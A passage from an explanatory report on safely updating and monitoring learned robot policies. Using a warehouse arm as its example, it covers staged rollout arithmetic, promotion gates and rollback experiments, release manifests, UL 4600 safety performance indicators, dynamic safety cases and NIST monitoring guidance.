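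In a limited release, the candidate controls real robots for the first time. An arm can run only one version at a time, so engineers divide the work between versions by robot or by shift. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 arms in service and installs a candidate on ten of them, and the candidate has a fault that appears once in 10,000 picks. A bench test of 200 picks has only a 2% chance of revealing the fault. If the ten arms each make 500 picks an hour for 16 hours a day, they make 80,000 picks in total, and the fault will appear about eight times on the first day. If the manufacturer had updated all 1,000 arms at once, it would have appeared about 800 times.

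Rarer faults take longer to detect. If a fault occurs once in a million picks, ten arms must run for about 37 days to have a 95% chance of it appearing at least once, and it will probably not appear in a one-week trial. The waiting time at each step should therefore depend on the number of picks and on how serious the feared fault is.

The manufacturer will learn less from testing the new version on ten arms in one bright, tidy warehouse than on ten spread across old and new grippers, dim corners and awkward products. The arms still running the old version make a useful comparison group because they handle the same new packaging in the same week. People who work beside the first ten arms take on more risk than everyone else, so the manufacturer should tell them about the trial, start at reduced speed and leave every independent safeguard in place.

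If the limited release goes well, the manufacturer widens it in steps, perhaps to 10% of the fleet and then to half. The case for widening it in steps rests mostly on arithmetic and on experience with ordinary software. *Governed Capability Evolution* tested a single simulated robot and lists staged release across several robots as future work.

### How many trials it takes to compare two versions

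Suppose the old version completes 90% of its picks and the candidate may have slipped to 80%. A team wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of noticing a slip of this size. The number of trials it needs for each version is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket measures how much success counts vary by luck, and the last term is the square of the difference the team wants to detect. With only 30 trials of each version, the team would notice the slip at most about one time in five.

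A drop in performance is harder to detect when the robot is more reliable. A fall in success rate from 99% to 98% doubles the number of failures, but detecting it with the same confidence takes about 2,300 trials of each version. An arm that picks every few seconds can complete those trials in a day, but they would take weeks for a task that a technician has to reset by hand each time.

A fixed number of trials also wastes effort when the answer is clear early. But checking the results as they come in and stopping once the difference looks significant raises the false positive rate of an ordinary test, from 5% to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks. Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, account for repeated checks. Robotics researchers have recently adapted them to compare policies with few trials.

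In a simple sequential test for the arm, the team runs both versions from the same starting layout and ignores pairs of trials in which both succeed or both fail. If the old version succeeds in 90% of trials and the candidate's success rate has dropped to 80%, the old version alone succeeds in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of pairs, and the candidate alone succeeds in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The old version then wins about 69% of the remaining pairs, compared with half if the versions are equally good. The team keeps a running score, which starts at zero.

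1. When only the old version succeeds, add 0.33.
2. When only the candidate succeeds, subtract 0.49.
3. If the score reaches 3.5, refuse the candidate.
4. If the score falls to −1.6, let the candidate through.

Each step is based on how much more likely the result is if the candidate has become worse than if it hasn't, and the two limits give roughly the same error rates as the fixed test. On average, the team needs about 130 trials of each version if the candidate's success rate has fallen to 80%, about 115 if both versions succeed 90% of the time, and about 30 if the candidate's rate has fallen to 50%. By chance, a comparison can run past 200, so a sensible plan also sets a maximum.

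Stopping early has a safety drawback because a candidate approved after 60 picks has handled fewer kinds of packaging than one that made 200, so the team should set a minimum number of trials for each hazard it worries about. If a team trains ten candidates and picks the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* cites a project called AgenticRobotics in which the version that ranked highest on the selection tasks did not rank highest on other tasks. The gate should therefore include trials that the team did not use to choose the candidate.

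### A gate and a rollback rule against damaged versions

The same paper reports a direct test of both mechanisms on a simulated task in which two robot arms insert a peg. The researchers ran a training program for 13 rounds from each of four seeds, which are starting values for its random choices. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 of each run, they replaced the new candidate with a damaged one, made by adding random noise to all of its weights, for a total of 12 damaged versions.

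The researchers compared three ways of handling candidates. With no protection, every candidate went into service. With a gate, the candidate and the current version each performed 30 new episodes, and the candidate went into service only if its average reward was within 10% of the current version's. With rollback, every candidate went into service, but software restored the previous version if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The researchers used reward, the simulator's graded score for progress on the task, rather than success rate because success was rare and erratic. Under one unchanged training method, the best success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% depending on the seed.

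| Protection | Damaged versions stopped | Average change in reward when damage arrived | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 12 | 14.5% loss | One run did not recover from one injection |
| Gate | 12 of 12, before service | 1.0% gain | Refused 22.5% of undamaged candidates |
| Rollback | 9 of 12, after service began | 17.6% loss | No needless rollbacks |

The gate's perfect result is weak evidence, as the researchers point out. They chose enough noise to make a damaged version lose well over 10%. The 12 versions lost between 16.0% and 36.4% in testing, so a gate with a 10% limit was almost certain to stop them.

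The rate of refusals is more informative. Each run had ten undamaged candidates, and the gate rejected none of them in two runs, four in a third and five in the fourth, or nine out of 40 in total. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since ordinary training can also produce a worse version, but we can't tell from the experiment how many. The rate varied so much between runs that a team using this gate should expect very uneven delays. The gate also used 60 extra episodes per round, which take little effort in a simulator but a good deal on a physical robot.

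Rollback caught all three damaged versions in each of three runs and none in the fourth. Because the misses all came from one run, the result is closer to four observations than to 12. In the fourth run, the software measured losses of 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within its 15% allowance. It measured them against the median of the previous three rounds, a choice few people reviewing a release plan would question. Using the average instead would have put the last loss at 19.2% and triggered a rollback.

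Rollback did not shorten the recovery either. Reward usually returned to its earlier level after about 0.9 rounds, both with rollback and with no protection. The program trained a fresh candidate every round, which probably repaired most of the damage. A manufacturer that retrains its arm every three months would not have such frequent repairs, so rollback could help much more there than it did in this experiment.

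### Why small losses pass unseen

The researchers tested what the rollback rule could detect by damaging copies of the final version from each run by different amounts. They made three damaged copies per amount for each run and tested every copy for 30 episodes.

| Scale of the noise | Average loss of reward, best run to worst run | Triggers, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.3% to −0.5% | 0 |
| 0.05 | −7.7% to 0.9% | 0 |
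| 0.10 | −3.0% to 4.2% | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1.7% to 7.1% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1.1% to 12.7% | 0 |
| 0.35 | 10.9% to 21.7% | 5 |
| 0.50 | 17.7% to 27.5% | 11 |

A negative loss means that the version did better than its baseline. The rule never reacted to noise of 0.20 or less because none of those copies lost 15%. A team that sets the threshold at 15% has decided to tolerate smaller losses. Near the threshold, chance determines whether the rule reacts. At the highest noise level, two of the runs had average losses of about 18%, and the rule missed one of their six copies.

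The top row of the table points to another weakness. With no damage, the final version from one run scored 10.3% above its baseline on average, perhaps because it was better than the versions in the three rounds that set the baseline. It could therefore lose about 23% of its performance before falling 15% below the baseline.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose every new version of the warehouse arm's policy scores 7% lower than the one before. Each passes a gate that allows a 10% loss. The rollback rule compares it with the median of the last three versions, which is the score from two versions back, and finds a loss of 13.5%, just inside its limit. After ten updates, the arm would have less than half its original score without failing the gate or triggering a rollback. Testing every candidate against the originally approved version as well, with a limit on the total loss, would prevent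 this, though it adds a set of trials to each release.

All these figures describe reward on one simulated task. A gate on the warehouse arm would need separate limits for contact force, dropped items and entries into the walkway, because a candidate can raise its average score while doing worse on any of them. A few dozen trials also provide almost no evidence about injuries that happen once in a million hours, so a promotion gate does not weaken the case for an independent stop.

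### What strict screening gives up

*Governed Capability Evolution* tests a fuller process, with offline checks, shadow running, monitoring and rollback, on simulated tasks of grasping, aligning and placing objects. In the first experiment, the researchers screened 42 candidate versions, 24 of which they had deliberately made faulty. The offline checks accepted all 18 good versions and stopped 18 of the faulty ones. The six faulty versions that passed had scores close to the limit. The test favored the checks because the researchers designed most of the faults to violate the properties the checks examine, a limitation they acknowledge.

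A second experiment compared the full process with installing every candidate and with never updating, over six rounds of upgrades and 15 seeds.

| Approach | Task success in the last round | Active upgrades that led to unsafe behavior | Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every candidate | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| Full process | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

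The full process is much safer than installing every candidate, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. The researchers also conclude that it keeps most of the benefit of upgrading, but the averages don't support this. Installing every candidate raised success by 7.4 percentage points over never updating, while the full process raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. The results vary enough that the true gain from the full process could be somewhat larger or close to zero, so one could fairly question whether it is worth the effort compared with keeping a fixed policy. However, the comparison left out wear and changing surroundings, which make a fixed policy worse over time and are the main reasons advocates give for updating.

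A third experiment suggests a greater drawback to screening. The process stopped every faulty candidate under three sets of rules, but the paper reports a "false accept rate" of 54.4% under the loosest rules and 64.4% under those for robots working near people. These results conflict, because a process that stopped every faulty candidate can't have accepted any by mistake. The paper's discussion treats the figure as a measure of refusals, which would mean that strict screening rejected more than half of the good candidates.

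*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* shares all its authors with this paper, and both papers rely on simulators. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than two independent tests on physical robots would be.

### What a rollback has to restore

An approval covers a combination of parts, so a rollback has to restore the whole combination, not just the old weights. To make this possible, a release manifest lists every part with its exact version. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, the manifest for each skill includes its version, input and output formats, dependencies, permissions, permitted environments and rollback information. A manifest for the warehouse arm would need to list at least the following parts.

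| Part | What can go wrong if engineers restore only the old weights | What to do in a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Two files share a name, and someone loads the wrong one | Restore, and verify the checksum |
| Image preprocessing | The new software crops the picture differently, so items seem to have moved | Restore with the weights |
| Action scaling | The same output moves the gripper twice as far | Restore with the weights |
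| Controller gains, which set how hard the motors correct an error | Stiffer settings turn a light touch into a hard push | Restore with the weights |
| Firmware | Motors respond sooner or later than the old policy expects | Usually keep the current version, especially after a security fix |
| Calibration | The old values describe where the camera was before a technician moved it | Keep the current values and check them again |

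The last two rows show why an exact return is often impossible or unwise. Restoring old firmware may reopen a security hole, and many manufacturers block such downgrades to stop attackers from using them. Restoring old calibration values would be a mistake if the camera has moved. The arm then ends up with old weights, new firmware and current calibration, a combination that may never have run before. A manufacturer can prepare for this by retesting the fallback version whenever it changes the firmware, while the newer version is still working well.

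An experiment in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* shows how much performance can depend on software outside the weights. Four trained modules took turns controlling the simulated arms on a timer. Without changing the modules, the researchers changed one line of the program so that the module in control when the peg reached its goal kept control until the end. Average success across four seeds rose from 3.3% to 26.7%, with 30 episodes per seed under each rule. A manifest that listed only the four weight files would have been identical for both systems.

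The paper also shows, unintentionally, how record-keeping can fail. The developers listed software library versions that could not run their own program, because a function it needed had been removed. In the rollback experiment, the software restored old weights but did not rebuild each module's record of its best past reward, so later training could compare a module with a version no longer in use. For one set of runs, no weights survived. Version labels can also mislead. Raemaekers and colleagues, whom *Governed Capability Evolution* cites, found that about a third of software library releases contained changes that could break programs relying on them, whatever their version numbers implied. It is safer to generate the manifest from a working robot and then rehearse a full restoration using that manifest.

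### When the old version meets the same conditions

Even a perfect rollback to an older policy does little to fix problems caused by wear or changes at the site. The older policy may also handle a supplier's new wrapping worse than the current one.

*Governed Capability Evolution* tested rollback under such conditions. The researchers put upgrades into service and then simulated sensor noise, slow actuators, a changed distribution of objects, or all three together. In each of five runs, the software attempted 12 rollbacks under each condition, 240 attempts in all. The success rates were 78.3% with sensor noise, 80.0% with changed objects, 81.7% with slow actuators and 78.3% with the combination. These average to the 79.6% given earlier, so about 49 attempts failed. (The abstract gives 79.8%, but the results table and the main text give 79.6%.)

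The researchers counted a rollback as successful if it restored "a safe, operational state", which includes a robot that works safely but slowly. Repositioning the robot was also much easier in the simulator, which can reset its position instantly. A physical arm may have to let go of a jammed item, back out of a tote and find a safe posture before anyone can change its software. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation leaves this out. The 79.6% success rate is therefore not a forecast for real fleets, which could do better with careful preparation or worse because of such obstacles.

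It helps to check in advance that rollback will work. The researchers recalculated results from the experiment's logs and estimated that the success rate would fall from 79.6% to 58.3% if the process admitted candidates without the recovery check. They didn't rerun the full experiment, but a drop is plausible. Without the recovery check, the process would admit candidates like the upgraded grasping version that dropped its alignment check.

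A staged release gives the manufacturer a quick way to tell a bad update from a changed environment. Suppose the ten arms with the new version start making more empty lifts. If neighboring arms with the old version show no increase, the update is the likely cause, and rollback should help. If both groups get worse together, rollback will probably achieve little, and the manufacturer should slow the arms or stop them from handling the new packaging while it investigates. This comparison requires some arms on the old version, which is a good reason to leave a few on it for a while.

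An arm should reach its exit state before it loads the old version of its policy. If it switches while holding a bottle, the old policy starts in a situation it may never have encountered.

### What stays behind, and who makes the switch

A rollback can't reverse physical harm, and boxes with the wrong items may already be on their way to customers. People may also have changed their habits. If the new version paused before each pick, packers may have learned to reach in during the pause. The old version doesn't pause, so they need to hear about the rollback before the arm restarts.

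The training data is easier to overlook. Suppose the robots recorded two weeks of picks under the faulty version, and engineers added those recordings to the next training set. Rolling back the weights doesn't remove the recordings, so the next candidate may learn the same fault. The team has to find out which recordings came from the faulty version and which other versions were trained on them.

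*RoboLineage* keeps the records needed for that search. Before training starts, its software freezes the chosen recordings in a "dataset lock". Each trained version is linked to its lock, to its parent (the version it was developed from), and to the revision of the training code. An engineer can follow these links from one bad recording to every version trained on it. Reviewing the data before training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a test on 500 recordings, the system let about four (2.1%) of the 194 that experts had rejected into the main training set. A simpler method, which gave the video directly to a vision-language model, let in 16.0%.

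An operator must confirm any rollback the system recommends. A recommendation made at three in the morning is useful only if someone has already settled the details of the rollback. A deployment record for the warehouse arm might look like this.

| Entry | Warehouse arm |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Version 14, trained from version 13 |
| Evidence | Gate results against versions 13 and 1, and 80,000 picks on ten arms |
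| Rollback target | Version 12, last tested with the current firmware on 3 September |
| Approvals for release | Automation lead, plus the safety engineer if speed, force or reach has changed |
| Approval for rollback | Automation lead on shift, or the named deputy |
| Person who makes the switch | Shift technician, at the arm, once it has parked |
| Parts that stay current | Firmware and camera calibration |

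The record has to name a rollback version that someone has checked. In this example, that isn't the candidate's parent, version 13, which may share the fault or may be untested with the current firmware.

There is a reasonable case for automatic rollback, because software doesn't have to wait for a technician and the rule in the peg experiment made no needless rollbacks. But the same rule missed a quarter of the damaged versions, and an error in an automatic system could send 1,000 arms back to an unsuitable version at once. Parking an arm is usually safe, so software can do that immediately when a trigger fires. Choosing which version should then run the arm near people is riskier. It requires a person to judge whether the update, the machine or the site caused the trouble, and the arm can stay parked while they find out.

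## Monitor the claims on which approval rested

A promotion gate can show that a new version of a policy performs about as well as the old one on a test bench. The bench test doesn't detect changes in the field, such as packers reaching into the totes more often than was assumed at approval, or wear in the arm's brakes. Advocates of continuous monitoring therefore treat an approval as an argument based on assumptions about the robot, the site and the people there, and want those assumptions tested against field data for as long as the robot operates.

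Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University is a prominent advocate of this view. Engineers usually argue that a product is safe for a given use in a given environment. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) asks who enforces the limits of that environment, and what happens if it is "unknowable in full". A human driver who meets thick fog can slow down or pull over, even if nobody planned for fog. A robot with no driver or operator needs some other way to detect that its surroundings no longer match the conditions assumed in its approval, because otherwise an injury may be the first sign that an assumption was false.

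UL 4600, a standard from the US organization UL, turns this view into detailed requirements. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it does not cover a warehouse arm bolted to the floor, but its method still applies to other kinds of robots. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition, used light road vehicles as its example but noted that many of its prompts would apply to other autonomous systems. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) presented the standard to a group concerned with mine automation, and James (2026) reports that Koopman now discusses household robots and medical devices as well as robotaxis.

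### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, a claim states something about the system, an argument gives reasons to believe it, and evidence such as tests, analyses and simulations supports those reasons. Koopman (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, uses the example of a claim that a self-driving car avoids pedestrians. The argument is that the car detects pedestrians, steers around those it detects, and stops if it can't. Each of these is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence.

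For the warehouse arm, the main claim might be that it does not seriously injure anyone at the packing bench. Suppose a camera watches for approaching hands and slows the arm, and a light curtain, a row of beams on the packers' side of the totes, stops it when a hand breaks a beam. The argument could then rest on these claims:

- Packers reach into the totes at most 40 times a shift.
- The camera slows the arm before the hand arrives in all but one of every 1,000 reaches.
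- From a speed of 1 m/s, the arm brakes to a halt within 0.15 m.
- The policy rarely tries to leave the permitted workspace.
- The arm never presses on a person harder than the force limit.

All five claims rest on evidence collected before release. Someone may have counted reaches for two weeks in September, when the warehouse was quiet, and a technician may have tested the brakes when the arm was new. By December, the packers may be working faster and wearing gloves that keep the camera from detecting their hands. The September records would then no longer reflect conditions at the bench, even though they were accurate when made.

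### What makes a measurement a safety performance indicator

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case." The claim holds only while the measurement stays on the right side of the threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and someone has to fix the robot, the way people use it, or the safety argument.

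The definition excludes much of what companies measure. A camera's 1% rate of missed detections is not yet an indicator, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the robot works. Figures that an engineer calculates instead of measuring don't count either. Koopman and Kane also separate safety indicators from ordinary key performance indicators, which track how well a product does its job. Their example is how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes.

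Picks per hour is an ordinary performance measure for the warehouse arm. Empty lifts are a safety indicator only if they could falsify a claim in the safety case, such as the claim that failed picks seldom bring packers' hands into the totes. A manager can accept slow picking, but a breached safety indicator means that part of the reason for approving the arm no longer holds.

Crossing the threshold shows that the claim is false, but the claim can also be false while the indicator stays within the threshold. For example, if the light curtain counts only hands, it will miss a packer who leans over the tote with her head near the gripper.

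An indicator also doesn't have to stop a robot, as a runtime monitor might. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some kind per 100 million km. When a single car has such an incident, only the history of the whole fleet can show whether it was the one allowed or part of a run of them, and there may be nothing useful for the individual car to do.

### Why counting injuries is not enough

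Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes, injuries and deaths. Leading indicators measure things that should predict those outcomes, including missed detections, near misses and unexpected activations of a protective device. UL 4600 rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. TRL's *In-use monitoring of AVs*, a British report on how a regulator could monitor automated vehicles, recommends using both kinds.

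Near misses can reveal an increase in risk much sooner than injuries can, because they happen more often. Suppose the arm seriously injures someone once per million hours of operation, and a site runs ten arms for 16 hours a day. The site will wait about 17 years for an injury on average. If the risk triples, the average wait is still nearly six years. But if there are 100 near misses for every injury, the same increase in risk raises the number of near misses from about six a year to about 18, which an attentive safety officer could notice within months.

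Near-miss counts can be used to estimate injuries only if the ratio between the two is known and stays the same. Koopman (2020), in *Leading and Lagging Metrics (Metrics Episode 6)*, points out that the ratio of minor to severe crashes is known for human drivers but may be different for self-driving cars. A learned policy could have very few near misses and still cause severe collisions when it fails, and retraining might change the ratio again. UL 4600 therefore strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with later outcomes and recalibrating the indicators.

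Koopman also warns against choosing measurements because they are easy to collect. For example, a company can count presses of the emergency stop without any new equipment. If the count falls, the arm may have become safer, or the packers may have got used to it and stopped reacting. Before using the count as a leading indicator, the company needs a reason to think it predicts injuries, and should also record that reason in the safety case.

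### Defining, collecting and responding

Published lists of indicators often don't explain why monitoring them should keep a system safe. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) set out this reasoning as a separate safety argument. Its top-level claim is that the indicators keep a given safety case valid throughout the product's life. This claim holds only if engineers define suitable indicators, collect and analyze breaches in time, and respond adequately.

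To show that the indicators are well defined, engineers need lagging indicators for every kind of incident, loss and near miss, and leading indicators that give enough warning to act. The indicators must also cover the important parts of the safety case, though Ratiu and colleagues accept that a large case will have too many claims to give each one an indicator. UL 4600 requires a record of which configuration produced each reading. If the manufacturer pools readings from policy versions 12 and 13, or from two kinds of gripper, the average may hide a serious fault in one of them.

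Collecting data depends on robust logging and transmission, and every breach needs a root-cause analysis. The time allowed for that analysis depends on the fleet's exposure in the meantime. A fleet of 1,000 warehouse arms may complete 56 million more picks during a week-long investigation.

A response can change the safety case, the way people operate the robot, or the robot itself. Changes to operation range from lower speeds and more frequent maintenance to a smaller operating domain or grounding the whole fleet. Retraining the policy changes the robot and usually takes longer, so it makes sense to restrict the robot before retraining it. Sometimes the right response is to rewrite the claim in the safety case. For example, if packers reach in 50 times a shift and a new analysis shows that the stop can handle this safely, the old limit of 40 was too strict and can be raised.

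Ratiu and colleagues call this initial work, and they have not tested it on a fleet. For now, it is useful as a checklist, which shows, for example, that a company with excellent sensors but nobody assigned to analyze the breaches has no working safety argument.

### From a failed claim to a change in risk

A breach shows that a claim has failed, but not how much more dangerous the robot has become. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced dynamic safety cases, which engineers revise as monitoring results arrive. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai try to estimate the increase in danger by connecting safety measurements to a model of how an accident would happen.

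The example is an aircraft that taxis itself. A neural network estimates its position from optical sensor data, and a conventional controller keeps it on the runway's centerline. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. The method has five steps.

1. Draw the chain from possible causes, such as obscured centerline markings, to the accident, and mark the barriers along it. One barrier disengages the neural network when the aircraft strays too far, and another is emergency braking.
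2. Use test results to estimate how often each cause occurs and how reliably each barrier works.
3. Give causes and barriers indicators, each with a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the number of operations or hours that the count covers.
4. Update the estimates with counts from service.
5. Recalculate the probability of the accident and divide it by the approved probability. The result is the risk ratio, and a value above 1 means that the risk has grown.

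In their illustration, disengagement worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. After release, operators let the aircraft stray further before disengaging the network, because this gets aircraft off the runway sooner. Judged by the original requirement, disengagement then fails in four of ten operations. Combining these results with the earlier tests lowers the success rate to (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10), or 71.4%. The estimated frequency of obscured markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes raise the probability of leaving the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a risk ratio of 1.49. The risk stays in the same broad category, so a reviewer who checked only the category would see no change.

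Operators then relax the emergency braking too. The probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved figure and above the permitted level. This may happen without any aircraft leaving the runway. Safety researchers call this gradual loss of margin practical drift. People loosen a protection to get more work done, nothing bad happens, and the looser setting becomes normal.

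A simplified version of this calculation can be applied to the warehouse arm. If packers reach in 40 times a shift and the camera misses one hand in 1,000, a packer reaches in undetected by the camera, with the arm at full speed, about once in 25 shifts. If in December packers reach in 80 times a shift and the camera misses three gloved hands in 1,000, this happens about once in four shifts. The light curtain still stops the arm each time, so there may be no injuries, but the site now depends on the curtain alone six times as often as the approval assumed.

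The taxiing numbers are illustrative, but the two updates rest on inconsistent assumptions. Denney and Pai count the six operations without a failure as successes when they update the reliability of disengagement, yet they assume that the markings were obscured only in the four operations where disengagement failed when they update the frequency of obscured markings. If disengagement was needed only four times, it failed every time, and its updated reliability should be 24 ÷ 36, or 66.7%. The same mistake is easy to make in a warehouse, where a thousand hours without a light curtain failure is no evidence that the curtain works if nobody reached in.

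Their sample threshold, at most two failures in ten operations, would also cause frequent alarms, because a barrier that worked as well as it did in the tests would breach it nearly half the time. The prototype software calculates with average values only and leaves out the uncertainty around them. Denney and Pai plan to correct this, but until they do, the risk ratio is more useful for spotting trends than for measuring danger precisely.

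### A monitoring plan for the warehouse arm

The plan below tests the five claims from the arm's safety case. The figures are illustrative, and a real plan would name a person for each role.

| Claim tested | Measurement and data source | Threshold | Review | Action after a breach | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packers reach in at most 40 times a shift | Reaches in the light-curtain log | Weekly average above 40 | Weekly | Cap speed at 0.25 m/s, then change staffing or layout | Packing supervisor |
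| The camera slows the arm before a hand arrives | Reaches that the light curtain recorded and the camera missed, from all sites | More than 1 in 1,000 | Weekly | Cap speed at 0.25 m/s at affected sites by remote update | Manufacturer's safety engineer |
| The arm brakes within 0.15 m from 1 m/s | Stop test with the heaviest permitted item, against a mark on the bench | Any longer stop | Weekly, and after brake repairs | Disable the arm until it passes again | Maintenance lead |
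| The policy rarely tries to leave its workspace | Takeovers by the fallback controller, from its log | More than 5 in a day | Daily | Keep the arm to the half of its workspace away from the walkway, and hold policy updates | Automation lead |
| No contact with a person exceeds the force limit | Wrist force sensor and first-aid records | One contact | Immediate, with a monthly comparison of the two records | Disable the arm and review the safety case | Site safety officer |

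The first four indicators are leading and the last is lagging. The camera indicator needs data from the whole fleet. At one arm working two shifts a day, there are about 560 reaches a week, so at the permitted rate the camera would miss a hand about once in two weeks, which is too few misses to judge by. At a thousand arms there are 560,000 reaches a week, enough to compare camera models and sites as well. The comparison with the light curtain also lets the manufacturer count hands that the camera never registered and that are therefore missing from its log.

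The monthly comparison in the last row is meant to catch contacts that the force sensor misses. If a packer goes to the first-aid room with a bruised hand and the sensor recorded no contact, either the sensor failed or the arm hit her with a part that the sensor doesn't cover.

### What NIST asks of a monitoring plan

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary, general guide to managing the risks of AI, and is revising the first version. Provision MANAGE 4.1 lists what a plan for monitoring after deployment should include, as reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. Compared with that list, the five indicators have several gaps.

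| Mechanism that NIST lists | In the arm's plan | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Input from users and other people involved | None | A short form on which packers can report near misses, and a person who must answer each one |
| Appeal and override | Packers can press the emergency stop | A way to contest a restart with someone who doesn't answer for the site's output |
| Decommissioning | None | A rule to retire the arm when brake parts or security patches run out |
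| Incident response | The force-limit indicator | Saving all logs before anyone restarts the arm |
| Recovery | Only the brake test has a condition for return | Evidence for each breached claim that it holds again |
| Change management | One action puts updates on hold | A review of all five thresholds for every new policy version, gripper or bench layout |

The form for packers is probably the most valuable addition, because people who work beside the arm notice things that no sensor counts, such as the arm starting to hesitate and then lunge. The last item also follows UL 4600, which requires developers to consider updating the indicators when they assess the effect of a software update.

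Elsewhere in the framework, NIST asks organizations to define roles, decide how often to hold reviews, and phase systems out without adding to the risk. EPIC, a US privacy organization, summarizes suggested actions in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, including documenting which residual risks an organization has accepted and preserving material for forensic use.

NIST's list is broader than the five indicators but much less specific. MANAGE 4.1 contains no thresholds and doesn't link measurements to the claims behind an approval. A company could set up every mechanism in the table and still have no rule for when to slow the arm. The framework is general because it has to suit a hiring program as well as a robot, so a robot operator needs to combine it with something like UL 4600.

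Neither source describes settled practice. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST. They found that best practices, validated methods and even common terms were still at an early stage, and they listed who should monitor and how often among the open questions. Their work mainly concerns generative AI. Braking distances and contact forces are easier to measure than the quality of a chatbot's answers, which gives robot operators an advantage.

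### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Critics object that indicators test only the assumptions someone thought of. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, for example, mirrors made a robot arm succeed less often, and few safety cases would mention mirrors. Ratiu and colleagues list eleven challenges to their own argument, including the possibility that no set of indicators can be sufficient for a complex system in an open and changing world.

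An indicator can detect an effect even if nobody foresaw its cause. If shiny packaging made the policy reach in the wrong direction, the fallback controller would take over more often, and the daily count of takeovers would rise. A slipping joint sensor or a badly retrained policy would also raise the count. Indicators that measure events close to the harm therefore cover more unknown causes than indicators designed to detect one particular fault, though they leave less time to react.

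Engineers can also count problems that the safety case didn't anticipate. Koopman suggests tracking how often serious problems result from a missing requirement, a missing test or a false assumption. A warehouse operator could check each incident against the safety case's list of hazards and count those involving unlisted hazards. If new ones keep appearing every week, the list is far from complete, and it is too early to widen the arm's operating domain. The count is meaningful only if people investigate odd but harmless events, and staff at a busy site have little incentive to do so.

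Ratiu and colleagues add what they call meta-indicators, which monitor the monitoring. Applied to the warehouse arm, several of them would work as follows.

| Observation | What it suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The arm injures someone, and no leading indicator had crossed its threshold | The indicators miss an important route to injury | Add indicators for that route |
| The camera indicator breaches again before engineers have analyzed the last breach | The team can't keep up | Take precautions immediately, without waiting for the analysis |
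| Engineers find no clear cause for repeated fallback takeovers | The logs lack the necessary detail | Improve the diagnostics |
| Reaches stay above 40 a shift after a change of layout | The change didn't work | Try another measure |
| Breaches continue at reduced speed | The restriction is too weak | Tighten it, and ground the fleet if necessary |

These checks are sensible, and most could run on records that the site already keeps. However, the check that most directly answers the objection is triggered only after somebody has been hurt. Monitoring can shorten the time a false assumption goes unnoticed and prevent further injuries, but it can't guarantee that nobody will be hurt first. The robots therefore still need an independent stop, and monitoring can show whether that stop is wearing out or being relied on too often.

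### Thresholds that suit the developer

The developer usually writes the claims, chooses the measurements and sets the thresholds, so it can choose thresholds that the robot will never breach. It could allow 200 reaches a shift, or define a near miss as a gap of less than 1 cm. If an indicator still breached its threshold, the developer could raise the threshold and call the change a recalibration. Koopman and Wu (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, rank the question of who decides what is safe enough, and on what data, as the leading ethical issue in deployment.

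Linking the threshold to the rest of the safety case makes this harder. The estimate of how often a hand meets a full-speed arm depends on the limit of 40 reaches. A developer who raises the limit to 80 doubles that estimate, and then has to show that the light curtain is reliable enough for twice as many demands. Denney and Pai also propose a formal check that every measurable part of the argument has a matching indicator, and that every indicator has a place in the argument. This check would expose a developer who quietly dropped the camera indicator, but not one whose safety case was lax from the start.

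Publishing release criteria offers some protection against loosening them later. Koopman (2024) recommends that companies state their release criteria in advance, track the results, and be more open about incidents and corrective actions. A company that has published a limit of one missed hand in 1,000 can't change it to three after a bad month without outsiders noticing.

The company must publish commitments specific enough for readers to check. For example, it could commit to capping the speed of every affected arm if the camera misses more than one hand in 1,000 over a week. A promise to monitor the fleet continuously and put safety first is too general, because no reading from any robot could show that the company had broken it. Readers also need the later readings, and the number of reaches they are based on, to check whether the company kept its commitment. A warehouse operator who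 can't find such figures can ask for them in the purchase contract.

When publication is voluntary, companies have a reason not to publish strict thresholds or report breaches. A company that does both may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if its own robots are safer. And even when a breach is public, the company still decides whether its robots keep running, unless a contract or a public authority can make it stop them.

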